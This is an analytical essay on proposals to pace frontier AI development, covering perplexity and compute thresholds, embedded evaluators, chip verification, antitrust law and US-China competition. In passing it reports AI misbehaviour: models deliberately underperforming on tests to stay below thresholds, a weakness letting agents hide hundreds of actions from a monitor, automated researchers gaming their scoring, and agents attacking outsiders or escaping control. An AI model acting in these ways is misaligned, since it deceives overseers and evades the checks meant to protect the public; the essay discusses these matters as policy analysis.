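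Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki acknowledging several weaknesses. Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A company that trains heavily on code will probably do better on a test made of code than an equally capable rival that trains more on other writing.

Even a common test text wouldn't fully solve this, because models divide text into tokens differently. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns that changing a model's vocabulary can lower its perplexity. Suppose a second model splits "barks" into "bark" and "s", and gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. The product is 0.2, the same probability the first model gave the whole word. But the second model's score is averaged over four tokens instead of three, so its perplexity is about 2.4 instead of 3.2, although it predicts the sentence no better.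 Testers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, if all the companies agreed to.

A more serious problem is that perplexity misses much of what makes recent models capable. When a model reasons for longer before it answers, it can solve much harder problems, but its perplexity stays the same. A company could therefore stop pretraining just short of the limit and then make the model far more dangerous by improving its reasoning and tools. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which is sensible but brings back many of the difficulties that a single number was meant to avoid.

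Perplexity also doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. A score can't show whether a model is better at biology or at hacking, and two models with the same score may be dangerous in different ways. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft's head of AI shares Pachocki's worry about comparing different companies' scores.

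Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some text is unpredictable to any reader. Suppose the lowest log-perplexity any model could reach on OpenAI's data were 0.60. The improvement of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would then have closed about a fifth of the remaining gap. The same improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of the gap left at that point. As models approach the lowest possible score, smaller improvements may bring larger jumps in ability, so regulators would have to set the limits closer together without knowing how close.

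Finally, outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because the test text comes from the company's private code. Using private text makes sense, since a model may have memorised anything on the public web. But other developers can't run the same test, and a company under a binding limit would have a reason to choose text that its model predicts badly. An independent agency could test every company's model on a secret collection of text. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, says the proposal doesn't specify who would verify that a company had met the safety milestone, so that step needs an independent checker too.

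In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. He is right that no single number measures it. Perplexity seems most useful as an early warning that officials could use to decide when to start more expensive tests of particular dangers.

### Caps on computing power

Regulators could avoid many of these measurement problems by limiting the computing power that companies use. Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^25 operations. In its June framework, Anthropic uses that figure to decide which companies the rules should cover. A cap would instead forbid training runs above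 a set number of operations, probably a much higher one.

A company knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, so a cap on size could prevent a dangerous model from being built. The cap would work the same way even if the model recognised tests or hid its abilities.

ChinaTalk treats limits on inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research, as the most representative form of pacing so far. It notes that each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that loses half its computing power falls only about 30% of a step behind, because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3. A cap on computing power would therefore have to be severe to slow progress much.

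Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on inputs, which he concedes in his September essay may be "gameable". Anthropic's June framework gives another reason, which is that dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a training run just under a fixed cap could produce a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing power. The cap would have to be halved every year to keep capability from rising.

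A company could also get around a cap on training by using more computing power afterwards, to let the model reason for longer or to run thousands of copies at once. A cap would stop a large but harmless model while allowing a smaller one designed to help with biological weapons. A threshold based on ability would better distinguish between the two.

But Amodei's choice makes collective limits depend much more on testing. A tester must show that a model has reached a threshold before a regulator can act, and somebody must compare two models to decide whether one is "much more capable". OpenAI's gates need both a measure of capability and evidence that the safeguards work. So the faults that weaken a company's own tests would weaken these limits too. A model that can deliberately do badly on a test without being caught could stay below a legal threshold as easily as a voluntary one.

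A collective limit would give testers more time and freedom from competitive pressure, which should make the tests better. It would also give companies a new reason to want low scores. Developers now like to announce that their model is the most capable, but they would be less eager to prove it if a high score stopped them from training the next one.

A law could combine the two approaches. Anthropic's June framework already does this to some extent, since it uses computing power and money to determine which companies must have their models tested. Lawmakers could add a high cap as a backstop, to limit the size of any unsafe model that the tests missed. They would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved, and it would sometimes block a safe model that had passed the tests.

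### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, think all of this is too weak. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

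Sanders compares the companies to a driver heading for a cliff, who should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. Casar says, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Their argument assumes that slower development would only postpone the disaster, which is true if nobody learns to control superintelligence. Amodei would reply that the extra time makes it more likely that somebody will learn.

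Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that pacing is inadequate because regulators can't safely approve models one at a time. In their view, nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be. They fear "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on as dangerously as before with official approval.

This is a strong argument against an agency that approves a model whenever its tests find nothing wrong. It is weaker against one that refuses permission until a company provides good evidence of safety, because such an agency could admit that its tests were poor and keep refusing. But companies and politicians would press it to approve models, especially if a model seemed likely to lead to new medicines or large profits. Supporters of a ban can reasonably doubt that an agency would keep refusing for years.

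80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that if companies paused building more powerful models tomorrow, customers could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. Businesses could keep finding new uses for them, and safety researchers could keep studying them.

The permanent ban would still need a test for when an AI had surpassed human abilities. Current models already outdo most people at finding flaws in software but make mistakes that few people would. A ban that applied only when an AI surpassed the best humans at everything might come too late, but one that applied when it surpassed them at any single task could outlaw chess programs. The temporary pause avoids this problem but would need a definition of "advanced" development, and one based on computing power would be the easiest to apply. The pause would last until the government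 had written its regulations, which might take many years, or the government might hurry and write weak ones.

OpenAI's ceiling and the Sanders–Casar ban would both limit AI relative to human abilities. OpenAI expects AI to exceed those abilities and wants society to decide by how much, whereas the bill would not allow AI to exceed them.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first. Yet according to the New Indian Express, his September essay sets out four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. If China agreed to a full pause and complied, that objection would be much weaker. His other objections would remain, since he thinks AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely.

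## Could collective limits be checked and enforced?

If a company agrees to slow down only when its rivals do, it needs a way to tell whether they have. Anyone can see when a rival puts a model on sale, but the proposed limits on training and self-improvement cover work inside companies. Inspectors would have to get access to the companies or look for physical signs of the work that are hard to hide.

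### Inspectors inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment on pace, and he cites bank supervision as a precedent. A large bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, so regulators station examiners inside the biggest banks to spot trouble before it harms the public. The examiners can read the bank's records and question its staff, and they work for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices.

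Anthropic announced its own version on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR employees much as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

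Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can make METR remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are much better than the ones METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, when it needed OpenAI's approval for its post. They also took some bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

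Evaluators do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will try to share details when there is a strong reason. The looped design that alarmed safety experts in OpenAI's Astra was part of its architecture, so under these terms, evaluators might learn of a similar change at Anthropic only if the company chose to tell them.

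No other evaluator has as much access to Anthropic as METR. SecureBio, in the lowest of the company's three tiers, does narrow reviews and needs approval to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but don't get the same access as an employee.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that regulators rotate the staff. Rotation helps keep examiners from growing too close to the people they supervise. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with what Anthropic produces. Still, METR needed internal data and interviews to find that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the finding was unflattering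 to the company.

### OpenAI's narrower arrangement

OpenAI began with a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors its internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

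In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
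| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

This work is useful, but it doesn't come with the access an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an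 employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, a rule that would discourage anyone with something awkward to report.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Three safety researchers it recently dismissed see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support their view.

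As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is the most serious gap for a collective limit. METR could study one training run thoroughly without learning that OpenAI had broken a promise not to start another.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them?

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says an evaluator must own no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing agency with a second-hand account of the earlier testing programme, OpenAI has paid outside assessors in money or subsidised computing and says it never ties payment to the results. Even so, an assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

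Banking offers a solution to this problem too. In the United States, national banks pay fees to the agency that supervises them, but the agency hires the examiners and decides where to send them. A law could set up the same arrangement for AI companies. It could also give evaluators the right to inspect every training run and interview any employee, which no company has yet offered to all its assessors. Qualified evaluators would still be scarce, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

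### What chips and power lines can show

An inspector with no access to a company could start by looking for its computers. Frontier training needs specialised chips that few companies can make, and very large buildings to run them in. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it performs about 3 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a 90-day training run of 10^27 operations needs roughly 320,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws about 450 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellites can photograph the building, and the electricity company knows who the customer is.

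Inspectors can't tell what a data center's chips are doing by looking at the building. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses even harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training producing answers for software to score.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests a way to check collective limits. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights the chip was working on. Developers would keep a full record of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints matched a declared run. They could also repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record was genuine.

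The sampling itself would be easy. Suppose a secret run uses 1% of a country's chips. An inspector who checks *n* random chips misses the run with probability 0.99^*n*, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 300. This is the rule of three again, and the inspector needs about the same sample for 10 million chips as for 1 million. It would be harder to stop owners from tampering with the fingerprints and to keep a complete register of the chips, which is necessary because an inspector can't sample a chip that a smuggler has kept off it.

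Better algorithms undermine chip counts just as they undermine a fixed cap on computing power. If the computing power needed halves every year, the run that once took 320,000 chips would take 40,000 after three years. Those chips would draw about 56 megawatts, an ordinary load for a data centre. A company that spread the run over a year instead of 90 days would need only about 10,000 chips. Each time governments lowered the threshold to keep up, the rules would cover more sites and more companies with no interest in building a frontier model.

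Inspectors also couldn't use chip counts to check Amodei's proposed waiting period, because a company's data centre looks the same whether the old model or the new one is writing the next model's code. They would need the company's internal records to tell which model was being used, so a hardware register could supplement embedded evaluators but couldn't replace them.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

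If the companies agreed among themselves to go slower, the agreement might break American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some kinds outright, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could treat a pact to improve models more slowly as a limit on output, in which case even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to make the pact legal.

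The Supreme Court rejected an argument of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, and said that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. An AI company could answer that a rogue swarm of agents threatens everyone, whereas a client who hires a cheap engineer takes on much of the risk himself. That difference is real but may not persuade a court.

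The wording of an agreement would matter. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow capabilities with one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge similarly thinks the companies made their position harder to defend by stressing the slowdown, when they could have agreed on safety procedures that happened to delay releases. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees with the pessimists, arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects restrictions that serve a legitimate joint purpose.

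Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers lawfully worked together on technology to reduce emissions, but then agreed not to do better than the law required and were fined about $1 billion. AI companies that wrote a shared safety standard would have to avoid a similar understanding not to exceed it.

The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies, alleging that they had agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The subscribers would have to prove that an agreement exists, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. They object to companies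 that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. This objection puts the dispute between Amodei and Zuckerberg into legal terms.

### What government permission would change

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

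The companies may not need permission just to talk. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests a company could use the department's business-review process, in which officials say whether they would challenge a proposed arrangement.

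A favourable letter would help, but private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers could still sue for triple damages. A 2014 government statement allows companies to share technical warnings about cyberattacks, but it wouldn't stop those suits either, and Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether such agreements needed special protection.

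Congress could pass an exemption that also covered private lawsuits, but it could avoid most of the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself. Each company would then obey the law separately, and nobody would have to prove that a private agreement was reasonable. Even the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress to regulate them. Antitrust law is therefore a much bigger obstacle to OpenAI's proposal, which relies on an industry agreement, than to Amodei's proposed law.

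### What the law already requires

No law yet limits the pace of AI development, but several now regulate AI companies' safety work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later.

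| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require testing? | Yes, mostly by methods the company chooses | Yes, much as in California | Yes, including adversarial testing |
| Does it reach internal deployment? | Yes; large developers must assess the risks and send summaries to the state | Largely as in California | Partly; it covers the development of models sold in the EU |
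| Can officials block a dangerous model? | No | No | Yes; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it within the EU |
| Does it limit pace? | No | No | No |

The two American laws mainly require companies to publish what they do. A developer must have a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, but it writes the framework itself. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding independent evaluation and regular reports on overall risk. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat offence. Fines this small wouldn't deter a company that expected to earn billions from an early release.

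Europe has more power, since it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for one with sales of $50 billion. The Commission can also block a model from the European market, but it has no practical way to stop the company from using that model in California to build the next one.

States can also sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California took OpenAI to court in November, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a "loss of control", including the attack on Hugging Face. A large penalty might make other companies more careful, but it would come after the harm and have the general weaknesses of liability.

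### What the federal government has done

For a time in 2026, Washington seemed to be moving towards federal control. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a week in June when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn state rules into national ones. By August the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought this could in effect slow the field, although there was no formal agreement to slow down.

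President Trump then rejected the case for limits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as calling the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX". He has also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy" and wondered why companies would ask for rules that he thinks could bankrupt them. A quick vetting scheme could be compatible with this view, but Amodei's waiting period and capability thresholds are hard to reconcile with it.

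On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with several companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It contains no limit on pace, which may be why Meta and Nvidia could sign it alongside Anthropic.

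The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI cited it as a reason for its agreements with the four assessors. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the Justice Department drew on the accord in a December memo about corporate misuse of AI. Prosecutors could therefore judge a company's internal controls against the accord if that company committed a crime. But the department also said in the memo that it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI, so it is unlikely to act against a company that breaks a promise without breaking a law.

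### Reaching China

An American limit would not bind Chinese developers. The White House took a first step in September, when it hosted President Xi Jinping and announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to hold talks about AI. The hotline could help if agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese network, because Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. It needs no inspectors because it doesn't require either country to give anything up.

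A limit on training would need both the United States and China, and neither has much reason to trust the other. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that restrict its supply of advanced chips. China Daily, a state newspaper, objected to this combination, and Tom's Hardware quotes its complaint that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

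Export controls make verification harder in one respect, because they give Chinese companies a reason to buy chips secretly and to develop their own, and a register of chips is only useful if it is nearly complete. On the other hand, they slow Chinese developers down, which gives American ones more time. China might accept inspections in exchange for looser controls, but the United States would then give up part of its advantage before it knew whether the inspections worked.

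Britain has proposed an AI compact through the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the European Union. That would answer China Daily's objection about who is invited. But the G20 works by consensus and can't enforce its declarations, so it is better suited to agreeing on how countries report incidents than to enforcing a cap on training.

### Does the American lead leave room for a slowdown?

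If China won't join a slowdown, much depends on how far its models trail American ones. One recent comparison puts the gap at about six months. In the LessWrong thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), another writer notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had first passed that score on 23 April. A six-month gap is at the lower end of Amodei's estimate that the lead seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

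The comparison covers one index and only released models, and companies in both countries may have better unreleased ones. It also leaves out computing power. The United States has more, so it could run many more copies of a model that was no better than China's.

Abu Baker concludes that American companies could slow down for about a month without losing the lead, and that they could begin without an international agreement. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the lead is *L* months of progress at the usual pace, and American companies work at a fraction *s* of that pace for *T* months while Chinese companies work at a fraction *c*. The lead that remains is

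*L* − (*c* − *s*) × *T*.

With a six-month lead, the results are:

| American slowdown | Lead left if China keeps its usual pace | Lead left if China slows to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop for 1 month | 5 months | 5.2 months |
| Half pace for 6 months | 3 months | 4.2 months |
| Half pace for 12 months | None | 2.4 months |

The last column covers the case where China's progress depends partly on America's. Chinese developers can learn from American research and train their models on the outputs of American models, so they might slow down too if there were less to copy, though nobody knows by how much. They might instead speed up if they saw a chance to take the lead.

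Abu Baker thinks only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to coordinate. That leaves out SpaceXAI and Meta. Meta's best model came close to the top of one independent index in October. If Meta carried on alone, the country could keep its lead while the companies that had slowed down lost theirs.

The other reading is that even a short slowdown would shrink the United States' lead over China, which it can't easily regain. Each month of delay makes it more likely that a single Chinese advance will close the gap. A narrower lead would also make American companies less willing to pause later, when they might have found a more serious fault.

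A six-month lead over China would not give American companies enough time for the kind of slowdown that Amodei thinks would do the most good. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If American companies delayed those models by a year while Chinese companies kept up their usual pace, the first such model would appear in China six months into the delay. A longer American delay would not postpone that model further unless it also slowed China.

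Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty for limits meant to prevent misuse. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models. If those models stay six months behind American ones, people could download a model with a given ability about six months after an American agency first held that ability back, and the agency could not attach conditions to the copies. The delay would still give defenders time to prepare.

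The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern slowdowns of different lengths. If the six-month estimate of the American lead is right, a stop of a month or two would leave American companies ahead, so they or their government could try one without waiting for China. A delay of a year or more would leave them ahead only if China slowed down too or their lead were much longer.

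## What would a slowdown cost, and what would it buy?

Amodei's case for a slowdown depends on what researchers would do with the extra time. He thinks they could have done little with it in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any serious degree, so studying them would have revealed little about such faults. Today's models do misbehave, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

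The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four ways the co-founder would use the time gained from a slowdown: running AI companies more carefully, improving alignment, learning to read what happens inside a model, and testing for longer. The first is the most likely to help. For example, OpenAI needed no scientific discovery to switch on its existing monitors before the July tests. The other three depend on research, and nobody can predict when it will produce results.

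Amodei also wants the public to have time to decide how to use AI. He has compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who, he says, takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

### How fast does safety research produce results?

An extra year helps only if researchers can use it to make models safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that they can. In the study, teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, invented and tested training methods. Each team worked on one fault at a time, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false belief, or obeying instructions hidden in a document.

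Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five public tests, and a method scored above zero only if it improved the results on every test. The researchers kept another test hidden from the agents. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents reduced all ten faults they worked on. Their best methods also helped on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers had suggested methods, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison is unfair to the researchers, who had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

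Most of the models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, but one trial came closer to frontier practice. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet optimized for the same automated audit that produced these scores, so they may overstate its success.

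The study shows that research can be very fast when somebody has already described a fault and can measure it. The faults that worry Amodei most may be unknown, rare, or visible only when a model works for days. Chen and colleagues concede that their agents have nothing to improve when no test exists. They also did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a lucky score. They warn that a researcher more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring.

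More capable AI researchers could also mislead people unintentionally. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that if automated researchers find no way to align the next model, developers at least know that they have failed. It would be worse if the research looked convincing but contained errors that neither people nor other agents noticed. This is most likely on questions that can't be settled with a test score. GPT-6 Astra may already be an example of the problem, since it passed the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack and then attacked outsiders in AISI's simulation.

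Fast safety research strengthens the case for a slowdown only up to a point. If AI can reduce known faults within days, a company hardly needs a year to deal with them. But AI also speeds up work on capabilities, where researchers can usually tell sooner whether an idea has worked. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. A year would help most with the problems that take longer to solve, but there is little evidence about how much progress it would allow. Amodei's claim that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measured result.

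### What would people lose by waiting?

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, so delay is a personal matter for him. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions more deaths.

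That is close to an upper limit, because new treatments need trials and factories, and doctors need time to adopt them. Laboratories would also keep using today's models during a slowdown. If companies moved at half the usual pace for a year, they would lose six months of progress, not twelve.

The economic cost could also be large. If AI raised annual growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year delay would leave incomes about 7% lower in every later year (1.02/1.10 is about 0.93). But the United States has never sustained growth close to 10%, so most of this loss depends on a very optimistic forecast.

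Rivals outside the agreement could gain on the companies that slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump refusing to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic itself argues that democracies must lead in AI. In reply, Amodei proposes combining a slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against model theft. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* recommends similar protections, but it defends safety laws that mainly require disclosure, which delay companies far less than a slowdown would. Export controls would matter most in a long slowdown, since the American lead is already large enough to allow a short one.

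A limit could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Suppose a government caps the size of training runs for two years. Meanwhile, the number of chips a company can use doubles every year, and better methods also double what each chip can achieve every year. When the cap ends, the company can start a run 16 times as powerful as before. Society would then meet a much stronger model without having learned from the ones in between. A government could reduce this danger by raising the cap in small steps. Amodei's plan has less of this problem than a full pause, because companies would keep releasing better models.

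Bostrom lists other ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people would be less willing to accept one later. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, where outsiders see less. A short moratorium might also become permanent. These are only possibilities, but they make a good case for an agreed end date or a clear condition for ending the pause.

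### Who would gain power?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting Amodei design the remedy. Karpf argues that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei wrote his September essay, that every proposal in the essay would help the company, and that the company would revise any proposal that got in its way. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

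Karpf expects evaluators without government backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in scandal. He writes that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

Others doubt Amodei's motives more than Karpf does. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that a costly race to build the biggest models may make a poor sales pitch. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

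Karpf's argument is mostly about who should set the limits, and Amodei's November proposal partly addresses it by having an agency set the thresholds and the law require evaluators. Whether a limit protects the leader also depends on its design. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets others catch up, while a speed limit that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front. Expensive paperwork hurts newcomers more than large companies. The charge of protecting incumbents is therefore stronger against Amodei's waiting period than against OpenAI's ceiling, although exempting small companies would reduce the problem. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but the self-interest is a reason for legislators to write the details themselves.

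In his 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that wide access to AI keeps power out of the hands of a few companies. He expected that governments and large institutions, with more computing power, could then keep bad actors with similar models in check. This is reasonable in cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model to find and fix flaws first. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine may take far longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread. Spreading power among companies also does little about a model that none of them can control. Zuckerberg also has an interest in the argument, since Meta would gain if its rivals could not use regulation to shut it out.

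A regulator could become too powerful. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a control apparatus that moves society in a totalitarian direction. A government might abuse an agency's power to inspect every large data centre and forbid any model. To limit that risk, lawmakers could require court review and make the agency's powers expire unless renewed. But leaving the companies alone could also concentrate power, because the first one to automate its research might pull far ahead of everyone, including the government.

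### Could society prepare for failures instead?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict who can build powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They think restrictions are hard to enforce and leave control with a few companies, so a single failure affects everyone. They would put most of the defences closer to where the harm would happen. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, but the model may not be able to tell that an ordinary-looking message is part of a fraud.

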